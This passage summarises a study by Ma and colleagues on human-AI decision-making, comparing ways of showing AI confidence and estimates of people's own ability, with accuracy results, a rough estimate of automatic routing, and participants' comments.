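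All three ways of using the estimates beat both the AI alone and people alone, although the best of them added less than one correct answer in 20. Only one of the three, asking people to answer first, was significantly better than showing the AI's confidence. The other two fell just short of significance. The improvement came mainly from cases where the AI was wrong, because people copied its errors less often. When the AI was right, people's agreement with it did not change significantly.

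A router might have done better if it had used the same estimates to make the decision itself. Participants without the AI were right on about 80% of the cases that the AI got right, which implies that they were right on about 54% of those it got wrong. So on roughly 30% of all cases, either the person or the AI was right, but not both. Picking the right one in 76.4% of those cases would give an overall accuracy of about 79%. This figure is rough because it combines results from two groups of people, but it suggests that leaving the decision to the person lowered accuracy by a few points.

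The participants' comments help explain the loss. Of the 59 people who saw both estimates, 19 said they followed whichever was higher, but 15 ignored them. Fourteen doubted that software could estimate their ability, and one pointed out that the AI didn't know them. People were significantly more willing to accept the software's estimate of their ability when it only changed the order of the steps than when it appeared on a gauge beside the AI's.

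Ma and colleagues' software estimated who would be right on each case, but not whether a given participant would pay attention to the gauges. More accurate estimates would have made no difference for the 15 people who ignored them. Software that detected this could have stopped showing those participants the gauges and asked for their own answer first on the cases where they were more likely to be right.
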